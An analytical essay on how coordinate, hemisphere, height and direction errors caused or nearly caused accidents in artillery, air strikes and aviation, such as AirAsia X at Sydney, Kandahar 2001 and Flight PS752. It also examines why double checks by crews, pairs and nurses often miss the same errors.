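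His account of the shooting is more damaging to the story. He writes that the direction was difficult to judge at first because the German ships were end-on, but that British shots were still falling "very close to them at times". The shells threw up columns of water over 150 feet high. Gunners who saw these splashes fall regularly to the left would have adjusted their aim, whatever was wrong with the sights. The sights may not even have included the correction. Graney's colleague Guy Consolmagno believed they did not, though his only reference was an unsourced web page.

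Graney is right to call the story a myth, because nobody has produced contemporary evidence for it. The error it describes could occur in principle, but the story should not count as a real example.

### Which errors look wrong

A crew can catch many of these mistakes with a plausibility check, which tests whether a result fits within known limits. If a howitzer can fire 20 km and the computer places its target 10,000 km away, no firing solution exists, and somebody will recheck the coordinates. The same range limit would expose the 40 km error from misreading minutes as decimals.

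The error of 556 m is more dangerous because the target is still within range and probably on the same map sheet, so an officer who glances at the map may see nothing odd. To catch the error, he would have to compare the point with something the observer described, such as a bridge or a road junction. The 20-degree error in direction is easier to see, but only if someone checks the map or looks from behind the gun.

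Smaller errors can go unnoticed even after firing, because shells fired from the same gun with the same settings do not all land in the same place. According to the U.S. Army and Marine Corps' *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Field Artillery Manual Cannon Gunnery* (1996), when a 155 mm howitzer fires one particular charge at 6 km, half the shells land within 15 m of the average range and practically all within 60 m. From side to side, half land within 4 m of the average and practically all within 16 m.

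At that range, with an assumed flight time of 20 seconds and a latitude of 52 degrees, correcting for the wrong hemisphere would move the shells about 14 m sideways. An observer could put one such miss down to ordinary scatter. After several shells he might notice that they were all landing to one side, but a slightly wrong wind report would have the same effect. He would correct the aim and the fire would become accurate, so nobody would have a reason to look for the wrong setting.

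A huge error in the data can cause only a small error in the aim. Suppose a unit near Sydney sets its computer to the northern hemisphere, then enters the gun and the target as UTM coordinates. Both points move 10,000 km, but the computer subtracts one from the other, so it still calculates the right distance and grid direction, and the range check passes. Only corrections that depend on latitude go wrong, such as the one for the Earth's rotation. For a shell that travels 16 km in 50 seconds, the computer would allow for a drift of 49 m to the right when the real drift is 33 m to the left, so the shell would land about 80 m off.

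An operator who entered the wrong hemisphere only for the target would find out at once, but might never find out after making the same mistake for the unit's own position. A range check is therefore not enough to confirm the hemisphere. Someone has to compare the unit's position on the computer's display with a map or another source that gives the hemisphere.

### What has actually happened

No published inquiry appears to describe a shell, rocket or missile that went astray because someone confused the hemispheres or reversed a sign. The American bomb that hit friendly troops near Kandahar in 2001 and the missile that shot down Flight PS752 followed other kinds of position and direction errors.

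The lack of reported cases does not prove that coordinate errors are rare or justify assuming that they have caused accidents. Crews probably catch most hemisphere errors before firing, because the error puts the target out of range, and they have little reason to report an entry they corrected in seconds. Small sign errors may look like bad weather data. Armies also keep many of their investigations secret.

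The evidence for simple digit errors is better. A reporter who was with the 3rd Infantry Division's artillery headquarters in Iraq in April 2003 describes one in *Is A Mistake Free Sensor-To-Shooter Link Possible?* (2010). A rocket aimed at an Iraqi battery flew into a crowded city neighbourhood because one digit of the target's grid coordinates was wrong. A roomful of officers watched its track on a screen but could do nothing. The reporter does not say which digit was wrong or who had checked it.

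### AirAsia X at Sydney

One coordinate error in civil aviation is much more fully documented. On 10 March 2015, an AirAsia X Airbus A330 was preparing to fly from Sydney to Kuala Lumpur. To give the navigation system its starting position, the captain copied the coordinates from a sign outside the cockpit window. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed what followed in *Data entry and navigational issues involving Airbus A330-343X 9M-XXM* (2016).

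The longitude was 151 degrees 9.8 minutes east, which had to be entered as 15109.8, with no space between degrees and minutes. The captain left out the zero. The other digits were correct, but the system interpreted them as 01519.8, or 15 degrees 19.8 minutes east. This put the aircraft's recorded position off Cape Town, about 11,000 km away.

The first officer would normally have prepared the cockpit while the captain inspected the outside of the aircraft. That day they swapped jobs because the captain did not have his hearing protection. When the first officer came back, he checked the captain's entries but did not notice the mistake. He told investigators that he rarely found errors in this check.

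The system probably displayed a message asking the crew to realign it, but this closely resembled the routine message asking them to align it. The captain believed that the routine message could appear twice. Both pilots then compared the distance of the planned route with the paper flight plan. The figures agreed because the computer measured the route from the runway, not from the aircraft's supposed position. They also saw that the system rated its accuracy as high, but it had not yet had time to detect the conflict with GPS.

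The wrong longitude also made the compass headings on the main displays wrong. The system worked out true direction and converted it to magnetic direction using the variation stored for its position. Magnetic north was 12.56 degrees east of true north at Sydney but 23.57 degrees west at the false position, so the correction had the wrong sign and was off by about 36 degrees. On the runway, the displays showed a heading of 193 degrees when the aircraft was pointing at 155.

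A small standby compass measured the Earth's magnetic field directly and was unaffected. The pilots were supposed to compare it with the main displays, but in practice one of them read out a heading and both looked at the instruments and said "check", without reading out what each instrument showed. The ATSB also found from recorded data that the pilots' navigation displays had not both been in a mode that showed the heading, so the crew could not have made the full comparison. During taxiing, the crew could have seen on the map display that the airport was missing from around the aircraft, but they either skipped this check or did it with unsuitable settings.

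Shortly after take-off, the first officer engaged the autopilot to fly a heading of 170 degrees, but the false reading made the aircraft turn left onto 132 degrees, towards the departure path of the parallel runway. An air traffic controller saw the turn on radar and held another aircraft on the ground. He then had the crew read out the standby compass, which agreed with his radar, and used the difference to guide them. Bad weather prevented a return to Sydney, so they landed in Melbourne.

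An error of 11,000 km should have failed any plausibility check, yet it got past two pilots and several automatic safeguards, partly because it was so large. The aircraft's system would normally have reset its position to the start of the runway at take-off, but it could not make so large a correction in the time available. It also rejected the GPS signal, because the satellites were not where they should have been if the aircraft were near Cape Town, as the system had calculated. A gun's limited range gives a fire direction centre some protection that the pilots lacked, but only against errors that increase the computed distance between the gun and its target.

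The ATSB cites research in which people keying a seven-digit number into a telephone made mistakes 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, a fire direction centre that typed 20 target positions a day would make about four mistakes a week. Typing errors are therefore probably too common to blame on unusual carelessness, although a telephone keypad is a poor model of a military computer and people usually notice their slips straight away.

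Airbus had recommended that pilots adjust the position step by step with arrow keys instead of typing it, which makes a large error difficult. In 2013 it also released an optional upgrade that took the position from GPS and corrected any wrong manual entry, but this aircraft did not have it. By the time of the report, airlines had installed the upgrade on about 46 per cent of the 515 aircraft concerned. Airbus knew of 13 similar cases since 2010, all on aircraft without it. An army can use GPS to correct a gun's position in the same way, but not a target's, because it has no receiver at the target.

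## Firings and strikes that went wrong on position, height or direction

A GPS receiver measures only its own position. A soldier has to calculate a target's position from his own, using the direction and distance to the target, so one receiver can hold two sets of coordinates that look alike. On 5 December 2001, near Kandahar in southern Afghanistan, an American air controller radioed the receiver's own coordinates to a bomber instead of the target's.

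### Kandahar, 2001

American special forces escorting Hamid Karzai, who was about to become Afghanistan's interim leader, had made a clinic in the village of Showali Kowt their headquarters. Taliban fighters still held ridges across a river. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, an Air Force controller calculated the distance to the Taliban and radioed coordinates to a B-52. The aircraft's 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb landed about 100 feet from the clinic, among Afghan fighters and Americans.

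Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld did not yet know the cause when he listed possibilities in remarks broadcast by CNN (2001). He said someone could have got the coordinates wrong at the start, made a mistake sending or receiving them, or entered them incorrectly into the fire control system. The weapon could also have had a bent pin.

The coordinates were wrong from the start. A senior defence official cited in Loeb's *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (2002) said the controller had changed the battery in his GPS receiver. The old battery had died shortly after he entered the target's coordinates, according to Dawn's *Karzai lucky to be alive* (2002). After a battery change, the receiver automatically displayed its own location. The controller did not re-enter the target's coordinates and passed on the ones on the screen.

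Those figures would not have looked odd, because they were valid coordinates and their first digits probably matched the target's. Moving 1 km north or south changes a latitude by only about 0.009 of a degree. The controller knew that the Taliban were across the river, but he could not tell just by looking at the digits which side of the river they referred to.

According to StrategyPage (2002), a website on military affairs, the controller first worked out the target's position in degrees, minutes and seconds for Navy F-18s, then a few minutes later in decimal degrees, which the Air Force wanted, before he replaced the battery. The change of format was probably not the direct cause, because a conversion mistake is unlikely to have sent the bomb to the controller's own position. But it could have made the error harder to notice. A latitude of 31 degrees 45 minutes 36 seconds is the same as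 31.76 degrees, but someone comparing the two figures can't see at a glance that they agree. This part of the story is less certain than the battery change, because StrategyPage's account is second-hand and the Los Angeles Times does not mention the change of format.

The controller could have caught the mistake by comparing the coordinates on the screen with his own position. The two were the same, even though he had just calculated a distance to the enemy. None of these accounts describes anyone on the ground or in the aircraft making this comparison.

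Officials blamed the accident on training. The controller did not realise what the receiver would do when it restarted, as Time's *The Curse of 'Friendly Fire'* also recounts. Harel, in *Combat fire support*, blames the design. Returning to its own position is sensible when someone is using the receiver to navigate, but dangerous when he is using it to direct a bomb. Harel proposes that the equipment should keep the receiver in the mode that matches the task under way and raise an alarm if the mode changes by itself. This seems a better remedy than training alone, because the controller had to remember the reset while a dead battery was distracting him.

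Harel also thinks the bomber's crew could have prevented the accident by telling the controller where they intended to strike, but that depends on how they told him. If they had read the coordinates back, he would probably have compared them with his screen and found that they matched. He would have known at once that the point was wrong if they had plotted it and described it as a hilltop beside a clinic, on his side of the river.

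Published casualty figures differ mainly because officials revised them and never had a reliable count of the Afghans. *Two U.S. Troops Die in 2nd 'Friendly Fire' Accident* (Rhem, 2001) gave the first count of two Americans dead and as many as 20 injured. A third American died on the way to hospital, and *3 Americans killed, 19 wounded by 'friendly fire'* (Jelinek, 2001) reported three American and five Afghan dead. The Pentagon soon raised the Afghan toll to six. Months later, one of Karzai's bodyguards and his brother told the Los Angeles Times that about 25 Afghans had died. A spokesman for U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, said that he had no reason to challenge them and that the military did "not have good numbers". The best estimate is therefore three Americans and about 25 Afghans, although many later accounts repeat the figure of five Afghan deaths.

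In Djibouti in June 2003, a B-52 crew also aimed at a friendly position instead of the target, bombing U.S. Marines and killing one of them. According to a confidential Air Force report obtained by The Washington Times (2004), the navigators had moved their cross hairs onto the Marines' position, an "unacceptable technique", and then failed to make sure that the cross hairs were on the correct target. This time the navigators, not a device resetting itself, had put the friendly position into the aiming system, and they relied on a later step to replace it. The report held them solely responsible, but the Air Force then opened a second investigation.

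Cases like these reach the public mostly through leaks and unnamed officials. Rasmussen (2007), a U.S. Navy commander writing at a staff college, complained that the military had given the subject little scrutiny.

### Default values and the shells at Fort Drum

Near Kandahar, the receiver replaced a value that someone had entered. A default instead supplies a missing value, as when FADAC assumed high explosive because the operator had not specified a shell. Defaults save time and are right most of the time, but they are hard to check because they are usually legitimate values. Zero is a correct height for a target on the coast, so a second operator who sees a zero on the screen can't tell whether someone typed it.

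Programmers can leave the field blank and prevent the computer from calculating until someone fills it in. This adds a few seconds to every mission, and a hurried crew might type a zero to get past the prompt. A safer design would mark the values that nobody has confirmed, or take the height from a stored terrain map and show where the height came from.

Some accounts blame a default height for an accident at Fort Drum, an Army post in northern New York. On 20 March 2002, a howitzer crew on exercise fired two high-explosive shells that exploded about a mile and a half short of their target, near a tent where soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division were eating breakfast. The Associated Press's *Training accident kills one soldier, injures 14 others* (2002) places the soldiers about 200 yards from the edge of the target area. One of the injured died that night, bringing the toll to two dead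 and 13 wounded (AccessWDUN, *Second soldier dies after artillery shell accident near mess tent*).

Neither report gives a cause. A Defense Department spokeswoman expected the investigation to take six to nine months. The later explanation, that nobody entered the target's height and AFATDS used zero, should be treated as unconfirmed without the Army's findings to support it.

The error would at least have been in the right direction, making the shell land short. Fort Drum lies roughly 200 m above sea level. If the computer had the gun's true height but placed the target at sea level, it would have calculated a path that dropped an extra 200 m, and so aimed the gun too low. If both heights had defaulted to zero, most of the error would have cancelled out.

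The size of the miss is harder to explain. A shell falling at 20 degrees to the ground would have landed about 600 m short, a quarter of the reported distance. To land a mile and a half short for this reason alone, it would have had to fall at less than 10 degrees. A howitzer can fire that flat with a strong charge at a fairly short range, so the explanation is possible. But loading too weak a charge or setting the wrong elevation can also make a shell land well short.

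If the unit's safety limits for that charge included a minimum elevation calculated from the correct heights, checking against them should have caught an elevation low enough to drop shells near the camp. Either someone skipped the check or did it wrongly, the limits were based on the same wrong height as the computed elevation, or the mistake happened at the gun after the check. An investigator could tell which happened from the fire direction centre's record, the sight settings and the unused propellant.

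### Flight PS752, 2020

The shooting down of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in January 2020 involved an error in direction. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at two Iraqi bases used by American and allied troops, and it expected the United States to strike back. It moved mobile missile units to positions around the capital, some close to the international airport, and left the airport open. The flight took off for Kyiv at 06:12 on 8 January, about four hours after the attack on the bases. One of the missile units fired at it less than three minutes later, and all 176 people on board died.

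The unit was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles. If its direction system is not aligned with north, every bearing on the operator's display is off by the same angle. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation Factual Report* (2020) attributes a 107-degree misalignment to human error in the alignment procedure after the unit had moved. Iran's final report (2021) and the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) both give 105 degrees.

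The Iranian report of 2020 compares the aircraft's true position and course with what the operator saw:

| | True value | On the display |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing from the missile unit | 143° (south-east) | 250° (west-south-west) |
| Aircraft's course | 309° (north-west) | 52° (north-east) |

The two bearings differ by 107 degrees, but the two courses differ by 103. Binnie, in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*, points out that the report's map has 56 degrees instead of 52, which fits the 107-degree error. The 52 is probably a slip in the report's text, and it makes no difference to what the operator would have concluded.

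To the operator, an airliner climbing out of the airport looked like something approaching Tehran from the direction of Iraq. The commander of the force that operated the unit later said that the air defence network had warned of incoming cruise missiles several times that night. Experts told the Canadian investigators that the operator may also have been assigned a sector to watch. With the display turned by 105 degrees, a sector that seemed to face Iraq would have covered traffic from the airport.

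The misalignment did not spoil the missile's aim, because the same radar tracked the aircraft and guided the missile, so the error in direction affected both equally. Similarly, if a gun and its target are both entered in the same wrong hemisphere, the errors cancel out. The equipment could therefore hit an aircraft while showing its operator the wrong direction of approach.

He had some evidence that the target was not a cruise missile. The misalignment did not affect the aircraft's speed or climb, and an attacking missile would not normally climb steadily from near the ground. The aircraft's transponder, the device that identifies it to radar, was working. The Tor-M1 can also carry a camera, which might have picked up the airliner's flashing lights.

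It is hard to judge how much of this reached him, because the Canadian investigators did not know how precisely his equipment measured height, whether the camera was in use, or whether his vehicle had a device for querying transponders. A standard Russian device may not have been compatible with a civilian transponder. Their report is also inconsistent about the equipment. It states in one place that an operator using a Tor-M1 properly should be able to tell a cruise missile from a large airliner, and in another that the system can't easily do this by itself. Military controllers outside the vehicle had the best evidence, since they had approved the flight's departure and, according to Iran, were receiving civilian radar data on it.

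### When someone could have found the misalignment

The unit had reached its position at about midnight, and the Canadian investigators think it was probably operating for the six hours before the shootdown. Nine other flights left the airport in that time, eight of them after Iran had attacked the bases. If the unit was misaligned throughout, each of these flights would have appeared to come from the wrong direction. The unit's commanders should also have noticed that the bearings they sent did not match the unit's own. The investigators concluded that the commanders very likely missed many chances to correct the error.

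Iran's final report implies that the crew had much less time to find the error. According to the report, the crew moved the vehicle 100 metres at 04:54, which introduced the misalignment, and then left it on standby until 06:07. FlightGlobal notes that four flights took off between 05:00 and 05:39, and that Iran has not indicated whether the unit detected any. Experts told the Canadian team that the crew would have had less chance of noticing the problem if standby meant that the radar was off (chapter *Command and Control Failures*). In that case, Flight PS752 would have been the first departure the unit could see after the misalignment, and the crew would have had seven or eight minutes to find the error instead of six hours.

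The Government of Canada's investigators doubt the Iranian version because a crew on the highest level of alert would be unlikely to leave its radar off for more than an hour, and a vehicle that drives 100 metres under its own power does not normally need realigning. Loss of alignment is more likely after a journey by trailer with the power off, in which case the mistake would have occurred at midnight. But the investigators found no evidence that this had happened.

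The six-hour version also has a problem. If the unit saw the earlier flights coming from the south-west and asked about each one, as the procedure required, somebody must have repeatedly told it that they were airliners without asking why they were in the wrong place. This is possible, since a busy controller might answer the question and move on. But nobody has published a record of any such exchange, and the investigators inferred the exchanges from Iran's stated rules.

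In either version, the crew needed a reference outside the vehicle to find the error, because the aircraft, their tracks and the unit's assigned sector had all turned by the same angle on the display. A hand compass read a short distance from the vehicle would have revealed a misalignment of more than 100 degrees, even without correction for magnetic north. The crew should also have known that the airport lay to the south-east, so aircraft appearing low in the south-west would have been a reason to check the alignment.

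### Firing without an answer

The misalignment alone should not have brought down the airliner, because the operator was not allowed to fire on his own judgement. He had to report the target to a coordination centre and wait for an order. If he could not reach the centre, he had to hold fire.

According to the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's timeline, the operator detected the aircraft at 06:13:56 and tried to report it 25 seconds later. The message does not appear in the centre's recordings. He heard nothing back, waited another 20 seconds and fired a missile without an order. Thirty seconds later, with the target still flying, he fired a second, also without an order.

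Binnie suggests that the centre might have recognised the alignment error if the message had arrived, because the centre had cleared the same flight. But the message would have described a target in the south-west, where the centre should have had no such aircraft. To find the error, someone would have had to ask why only one unit could see the target, and then notice that this unit had not reported the airliner climbing in the south-east. A cautious controller could have saved the aircraft without finding the error, by refusing permission to fire at a target that no other radar showed.

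The rule about silence was sound. The operator's instructions had settled in advance what silence from the centre meant, so it was not ambiguous in the way an unanswered IFF query is. He broke the rule when he thought a missile was on its way, and crews of such units know that an attacker will usually try to destroy them first. Nothing in the equipment prevented him from firing without an order, and a written rule alone can be expected to fail sometimes when an operator is frightened.

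The evidence that the operator fired without approval comes mostly from Iran, which had an interest in blaming one operator. The Canadian team found nothing to contradict this claim, but it could not confirm that he had tried to call the centre. It found no evidence of jamming, though an overloaded network could have blocked the call. The team disagreed with Iran mainly about responsibility. Iran's final report treated military decisions as outside its scope, whereas the Canadian team blamed the officials who had placed missile units on high alert beside an open airport and the commanders who had failed to supervise those units. The Canadians had classified intelligence but no access to the operator or the unit's recorders, so their account of the command failures is weaker on what actually happened than on what should have happened.

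The operator relied on a wrong computer display, but that explains only part of his decision, because someone who fully believed the display and followed the instructions he had been given would have held fire.

### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130, a gunship that circles its target and fires from the side, struck a trauma centre run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had correct coordinates but had stopped relying on them. U.S. Central Command released its investigation in April 2016.

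Afghan forces wanted the gunship to attack a building that the Taliban had seized from the Afghan intelligence service, and supplied its correct coordinates. After someone fired a missile at the aircraft, the crew had moved farther from the city, and their targeting system was less accurate at that distance. When they entered the coordinates, the sensors pointed to an open field more than 300 metres from the building.

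The coordinates first led the sensors to a field, which the crew could see was not the target. They searched nearby for a building that matched the description they had received by radio, and settled on the hospital, about 400 metres from the correct building. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the same coordinates led the sensors to the intended building, but by then the crew were convinced by the description and did not go back to the coordinates. They also saw no hostile activity at the hospital, which should have made them doubt their choice.

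The crew's first doubt was reasonable, since blindly trusting the system would have meant firing into a field. When a target appears in a field, the coordinates may be wrong, the sensors may be pointing badly, or the description may be out of date. The crew mistakenly acted as if the coordinates were the problem, although they knew they had left their normal orbit. They replaced a precise position with a description that could fit more than one large building.

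This resembles algorithm aversion, but fixation on the first plausible building would explain the crew's behaviour equally well, and the investigation did not establish which mattered more. Either way, telling the crew to be more sceptical of the computer would not have protected the hospital. They needed to find out why the coordinates and the description disagreed, and to compare them again when the aircraft's position changed.

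Their headquarters could still have caught the mistake. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the coordinates of the building they were about to attack to the American headquarters at Bagram, which was directing the operation. The coordinates were the hospital's, but nobody there compared them with the headquarters' list of sites that American forces were not to strike, which included the hospital's position. MSF telephoned the Americans about 12 minutes into the attack, but the officers did not understand what was happening until the gunship had stopped firing, almost half an hour after the attack began.

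## Why a second check often misses the first error

The no-strike list at Bagram could have exposed the mistake at Kunduz because it did not depend on anything the gunship's crew had seen or decided. But in many double checks, the second person works from the same figures as the first, often after hearing the first person's answer, so whatever misled the first person can also mislead the second.

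### Multiplying two miss rates

Suppose that a fire direction officer misses one wrong solution in 100, and so does the sergeant who checks after him. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only one wrong solution in 10,000 will get past both. The correct rule is:

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses, given that the first has missed

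The sergeant's rate of one in 100 is an average over all errors, including easy ones that the officer would have caught anyway. The value of the second check depends on how often he misses the errors that the officer has already missed, and these may be much harder to see.

A second checker can miss the same errors as the first even if the two never speak. For example, two checkers might each miss 10 per cent of errors overall. If 90 per cent of errors are easy and 10 per cent are hard, each checker might miss 2 per cent of the easy ones and 82 per cent of the hard ones. Both would then miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or about 6.8 per cent of all errors, rather than the 1 per cent given by multiplying their average miss rates.

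People who work together have further reasons to miss the same things. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, point out that a checker who considers a colleague reliable expects to find the work correct, and may fail to see an error in plain view. They call the link between one person's failure and another's "dependence". It grows when two tasks are close together in time and place, and when the people doing them have similar training, status and responsibilities, as they do in most fire direction centres.

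Swain and Guttmann divided dependence into five levels, each with a formula for how often the second person misses an error that the first has missed. In the table, k is the second person's miss rate when working independently of the first. The last two columns assume that both people have a basic miss rate of 1 per cent.

| Dependence | Second person's miss rate | Rate when k is 1% | Errors in 10,000 that both miss |
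|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 1% | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 6% | 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 15% | 15 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 50.5% | about 50 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

Yang and Park (2026) show in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the five formulas have the same form. Each gives a probability some fraction of the way from k to 1, which is certain failure. The fraction is 0 for zero dependence and rises to 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1 as dependence increases.

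With high dependence, the second person's skill hardly matters. If training cut his basic miss rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the errors both people miss would fall only from 50.5 to 50.05 in 10,000. Reducing the dependence from high to low, with no extra training, would cut them to about 6.

### Where the numbers come from

A basic error rate of 1 per cent is plausible for simple work with coordinates. Swain and Guttmann describe a study in which 12 experienced inspectors measured the positions of holes in a steel plate. The inspectors read the instruments, gave each value a plus or minus sign and did some simple arithmetic. They made nine arithmetic errors in 698 opportunities, about 1.3 per cent, even though the study emphasised accuracy over speed.

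The fractions in the formulas have much less support. Swain and Guttmann chose them because the results seemed believable. They had tried placing the intermediate levels of dependence a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way to certain failure, but rejected this because even low dependence would then have raised joint misses from 1 in 10,000 to about 25 in 10,000. They described much of their handbook as judgement and asked others to test it.

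Analysts have used the formulas unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park have begun to test them with records of students operating a simulated nuclear plant. In their eight example pairs of actions, the fraction ranged from about 20 to 100 per cent, well above the value for low dependence. But each estimate rests on only one or two students who failed both actions, and the examples include no pairs where no student failed both. The same student also performed both actions, whereas a double check normally involves two people. The formulas therefore show how inaccurate simple multiplication can be, but analysts can't use them to predict how many errors a particular fire direction centre will miss.

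### What checkers usually catch

Swain and Guttmann also estimated how often a checker misses a colleague's error. They put it at 10 per cent for a routine check with a written list and 20 per cent without one. When the check was an unusual request, such as asking a supervisor to check a novice's work, they assumed 5 per cent because the checker would pay more attention. If the checker had to take a measurement himself, they assumed 1 per cent. They had no data on checkers in nuclear plants and extrapolated from factories, where inspectors had found between 30 and 90 per cent of defects.

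They were more pessimistic about adding more checkers. They assumed that a second checker would miss half of what the first had missed, and that a third would catch nothing. They cited an experiment in an electronics factory in which the first inspection found 45 per cent of the defects and the next two found about 15 per cent each. Later inspections found much less, and those after the sixth found essentially nothing. If each inspection had independently caught 45 per cent of the remaining defects, six would have found 97 per cent. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge, so bored crews might do worse.

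All these estimates assume that the check takes place. Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where an inspector was supposed to look up the correct tightness for a bolt and watch the meter on the wrench while an assembler tightened it. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler for the figure, then stood behind him while the assembler looked back at the inspector rather than at the meter. Eventually the inspector said "OK, that's it". An analyst who assumed that this inspection caught 90 per cent of errors would have underestimated the failures tenfold. Gun crews can also go through a check without verifying anything, and missed checks contributed to a British artillery accident on Salisbury Plain in 2014.

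### Four kinds of check

An analyst using the formulas still has to judge how dependent a check is. In fire control, that depends largely on how much of the first person's or computer's work the second one reuses. Four common checks, from narrowest to broadest, are reading a number back, entering the same data again, running a second computer with the same settings, and deriving the answer from another source.

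Reading a number back catches digits that the listener misheard or wrote down incorrectly. If the observer gave the wrong number to begin with, the read-back will miss the error, because he will hear the same number repeated and confirm it.

Having a second person enter the data catches typing slips, since two people seldom hit the same wrong key. It works less well when something on the page led to the mistake. Swain and Guttmann use the example of a man checking his own tax return. If he adds a column from top to bottom again, they expect high dependence between the check and the first attempt. Adding from the bottom up reduces the dependence to low, but not to zero, because he will probably misread a badly written 3 as an 8 again. If he waits a day and starts over, his arithmetic may be practically independent of the first attempt, but he is still likely to misread an ambiguous instruction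 the same way. Two soldiers who share a wrong idea of what a coordinate means are likewise likely to make the same error.

A second computer can expose a fault in the first, and different software may expose a programming error. But crews often set up both computers from the same instructions, so a mistake in those instructions can affect both. Swain and Guttmann analysed a similar problem with a technician who calibrates three instruments. If he got each one wrong independently once in 100 times, he would get all three wrong once in a million. But a mistake in setting up his test equipment would affect all three. They assumed that he made this mistake once in 100 times, and that nine times in ten he would become suspicious when the second instrument also seemed to need adjusting. He would then get all three wrong once in 1,000 times, a thousand times as often as if the errors were independent.

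Deriving the answer from another source can catch errors in the data and settings. For example, an officer can estimate the target's position from a map and the observer's description of the ground. The source has to be truly different. An accountant who works only from a client's list of expenses can correct the arithmetic but cannot detect a believable expense that the client got wrong. This broader check is also usually the least precise. A map estimate good to 100 m will not reveal a 40 m typing error, which entering the data again probably would, so a centre that adopts the broader check still needs the narrower ones.

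### A wrong hemisphere passes three checks

In the earlier example, a unit near Sydney misses by about 80 m at a range of 16 km because it has set its computer to the northern hemisphere.

The radio operator reads the target's easting and northing back to the observer, who confirms them. Both numbers are correct, but neither indicates the hemisphere. A second soldier then enters the same digits and gets the same solution. He has no reason to change the hemisphere setting, which someone chose when the unit started the computer that morning. Finally, the crew runs the mission on the backup computer, which gives an identical solution because they set it up from the same card as the first.

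After three successful checks, the officer has good reason to believe that the radio message and the typing were correct and that the machine was working, but he has learned nothing about whether the hemisphere is right. If he takes the three agreements as proof that the whole solution is right, he will be more confident in the error than he was before the checks.

Even a check from another source can fail if it tests the wrong thing. The officer could measure the distance and direction to the target on a paper map, and both would match the computer's values, which are correct. A manual calculation might differ by 80 m, but he could easily attribute this to approximation. The unit's own latitude on the display would reveal the mistake, but only if he read the letter or sign as well as the digits, because the digits are the same for 33.9 degrees north and 33.9 degrees south.

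### Crews and pairs

Experiments have found surprisingly little benefit from adding a second person to help catch a computer's errors, although that person can notice things the first overlooks even when both share the computer's data. In her follow-up to the gauge experiment, Skitka compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone. In each pair, a "pilot" did the tracking and pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch the gauges and map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

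Across the experiment, crews and individuals missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, and followed 3.25 of its six wrong prompts. Having a co-pilot did not significantly change either figure. If two people had each independently missed 31 per cent of the unannounced events, and either could have raised the alarm, the pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six.

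Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (*Automation bias and errors*, 2000) concluded from the experiment that teams and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds of error. That slightly overstates the evidence, because a study of this size could have missed a modest benefit from working in teams. The co-pilots also had a distracting job and could not press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a problem had to tell the pilot in time. But these conditions make the experiment more like a fire direction centre, where the person checking usually has other work and someone else sends the solution to the guns.

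A parallel NASA study found that professional pilots in two-person crews also made these errors. It included no pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

Pairs may do badly because each person makes less effort. Psychologists call this "social loafing", and it can be unintentional. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

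In *Monitoring and cross-checking automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey gave 36 people three tasks modelled on the control room of a chemical plant. One task was to cross-check an automated process that seldom failed. Some participants were solely responsible for this check, while others believed a second crew member was doing it at the same time. Those who believed they had a partner checked less, and the two partners' checks combined did not differ significantly from the total for one person working alone.

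*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two larger tests of the idea. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only a team score made significantly fewer cross-checks than people working alone, and found 25 per cent fewer of the automation's failures. The two partners' combined results were no better than one person's.

Reduced effort may not fully explain that last result. If each partner finds 25 per cent fewer failures than a person working alone, but their misses are independent, the pair should still beat the single person unless that person already finds about 89 per cent of the failures. Below that level, if pairs showed no advantage, either the partners overlooked many of the same failures or the advantage was too small for the experiments to detect. Loafing and dependence can therefore add up, because each partner checks less carefully and both miss some of the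 same failures.

Other pairs in the same experiments, who expected feedback on their individual performance, monitored about as well as people working alone and found more failures as a team. A fire direction centre that records only whether the final solution was right gives neither checker this incentive.

People may also relax when their partner is a machine. According to Gizmodo, participants in the experiment in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) found fewer defects in circuit boards if they had been told that a competent robot had already checked the boards. A fire direction officer who knows that the software has tested a solution against its limits could relax in the same way, although the software may have tested only whether the target was in range.

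### Double-checked medicines

Hospitals offer the best evidence on double checks in daily work. Many require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them to a patient. Koyama and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), reviewed 13 studies of the practice and rated only three as good quality. One of these found fewer errors with double checking, another found no difference, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 studies examined whether double checking reduced harm to patients. Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether checks by two nurses were better than checks by one.

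Westbrook and colleagues (2021) then published a much larger study, in which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to children at one hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses carried out some form of complete double check for more than 93 per cent of them, but only 36 checks, or 1 per cent, were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second nurse's answer, such as the dose she had calculated. The researchers call this a "primed" check.

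Among doses that required a double check, those that received one were about as likely to involve an error as those that did not (odds ratio 0.89, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

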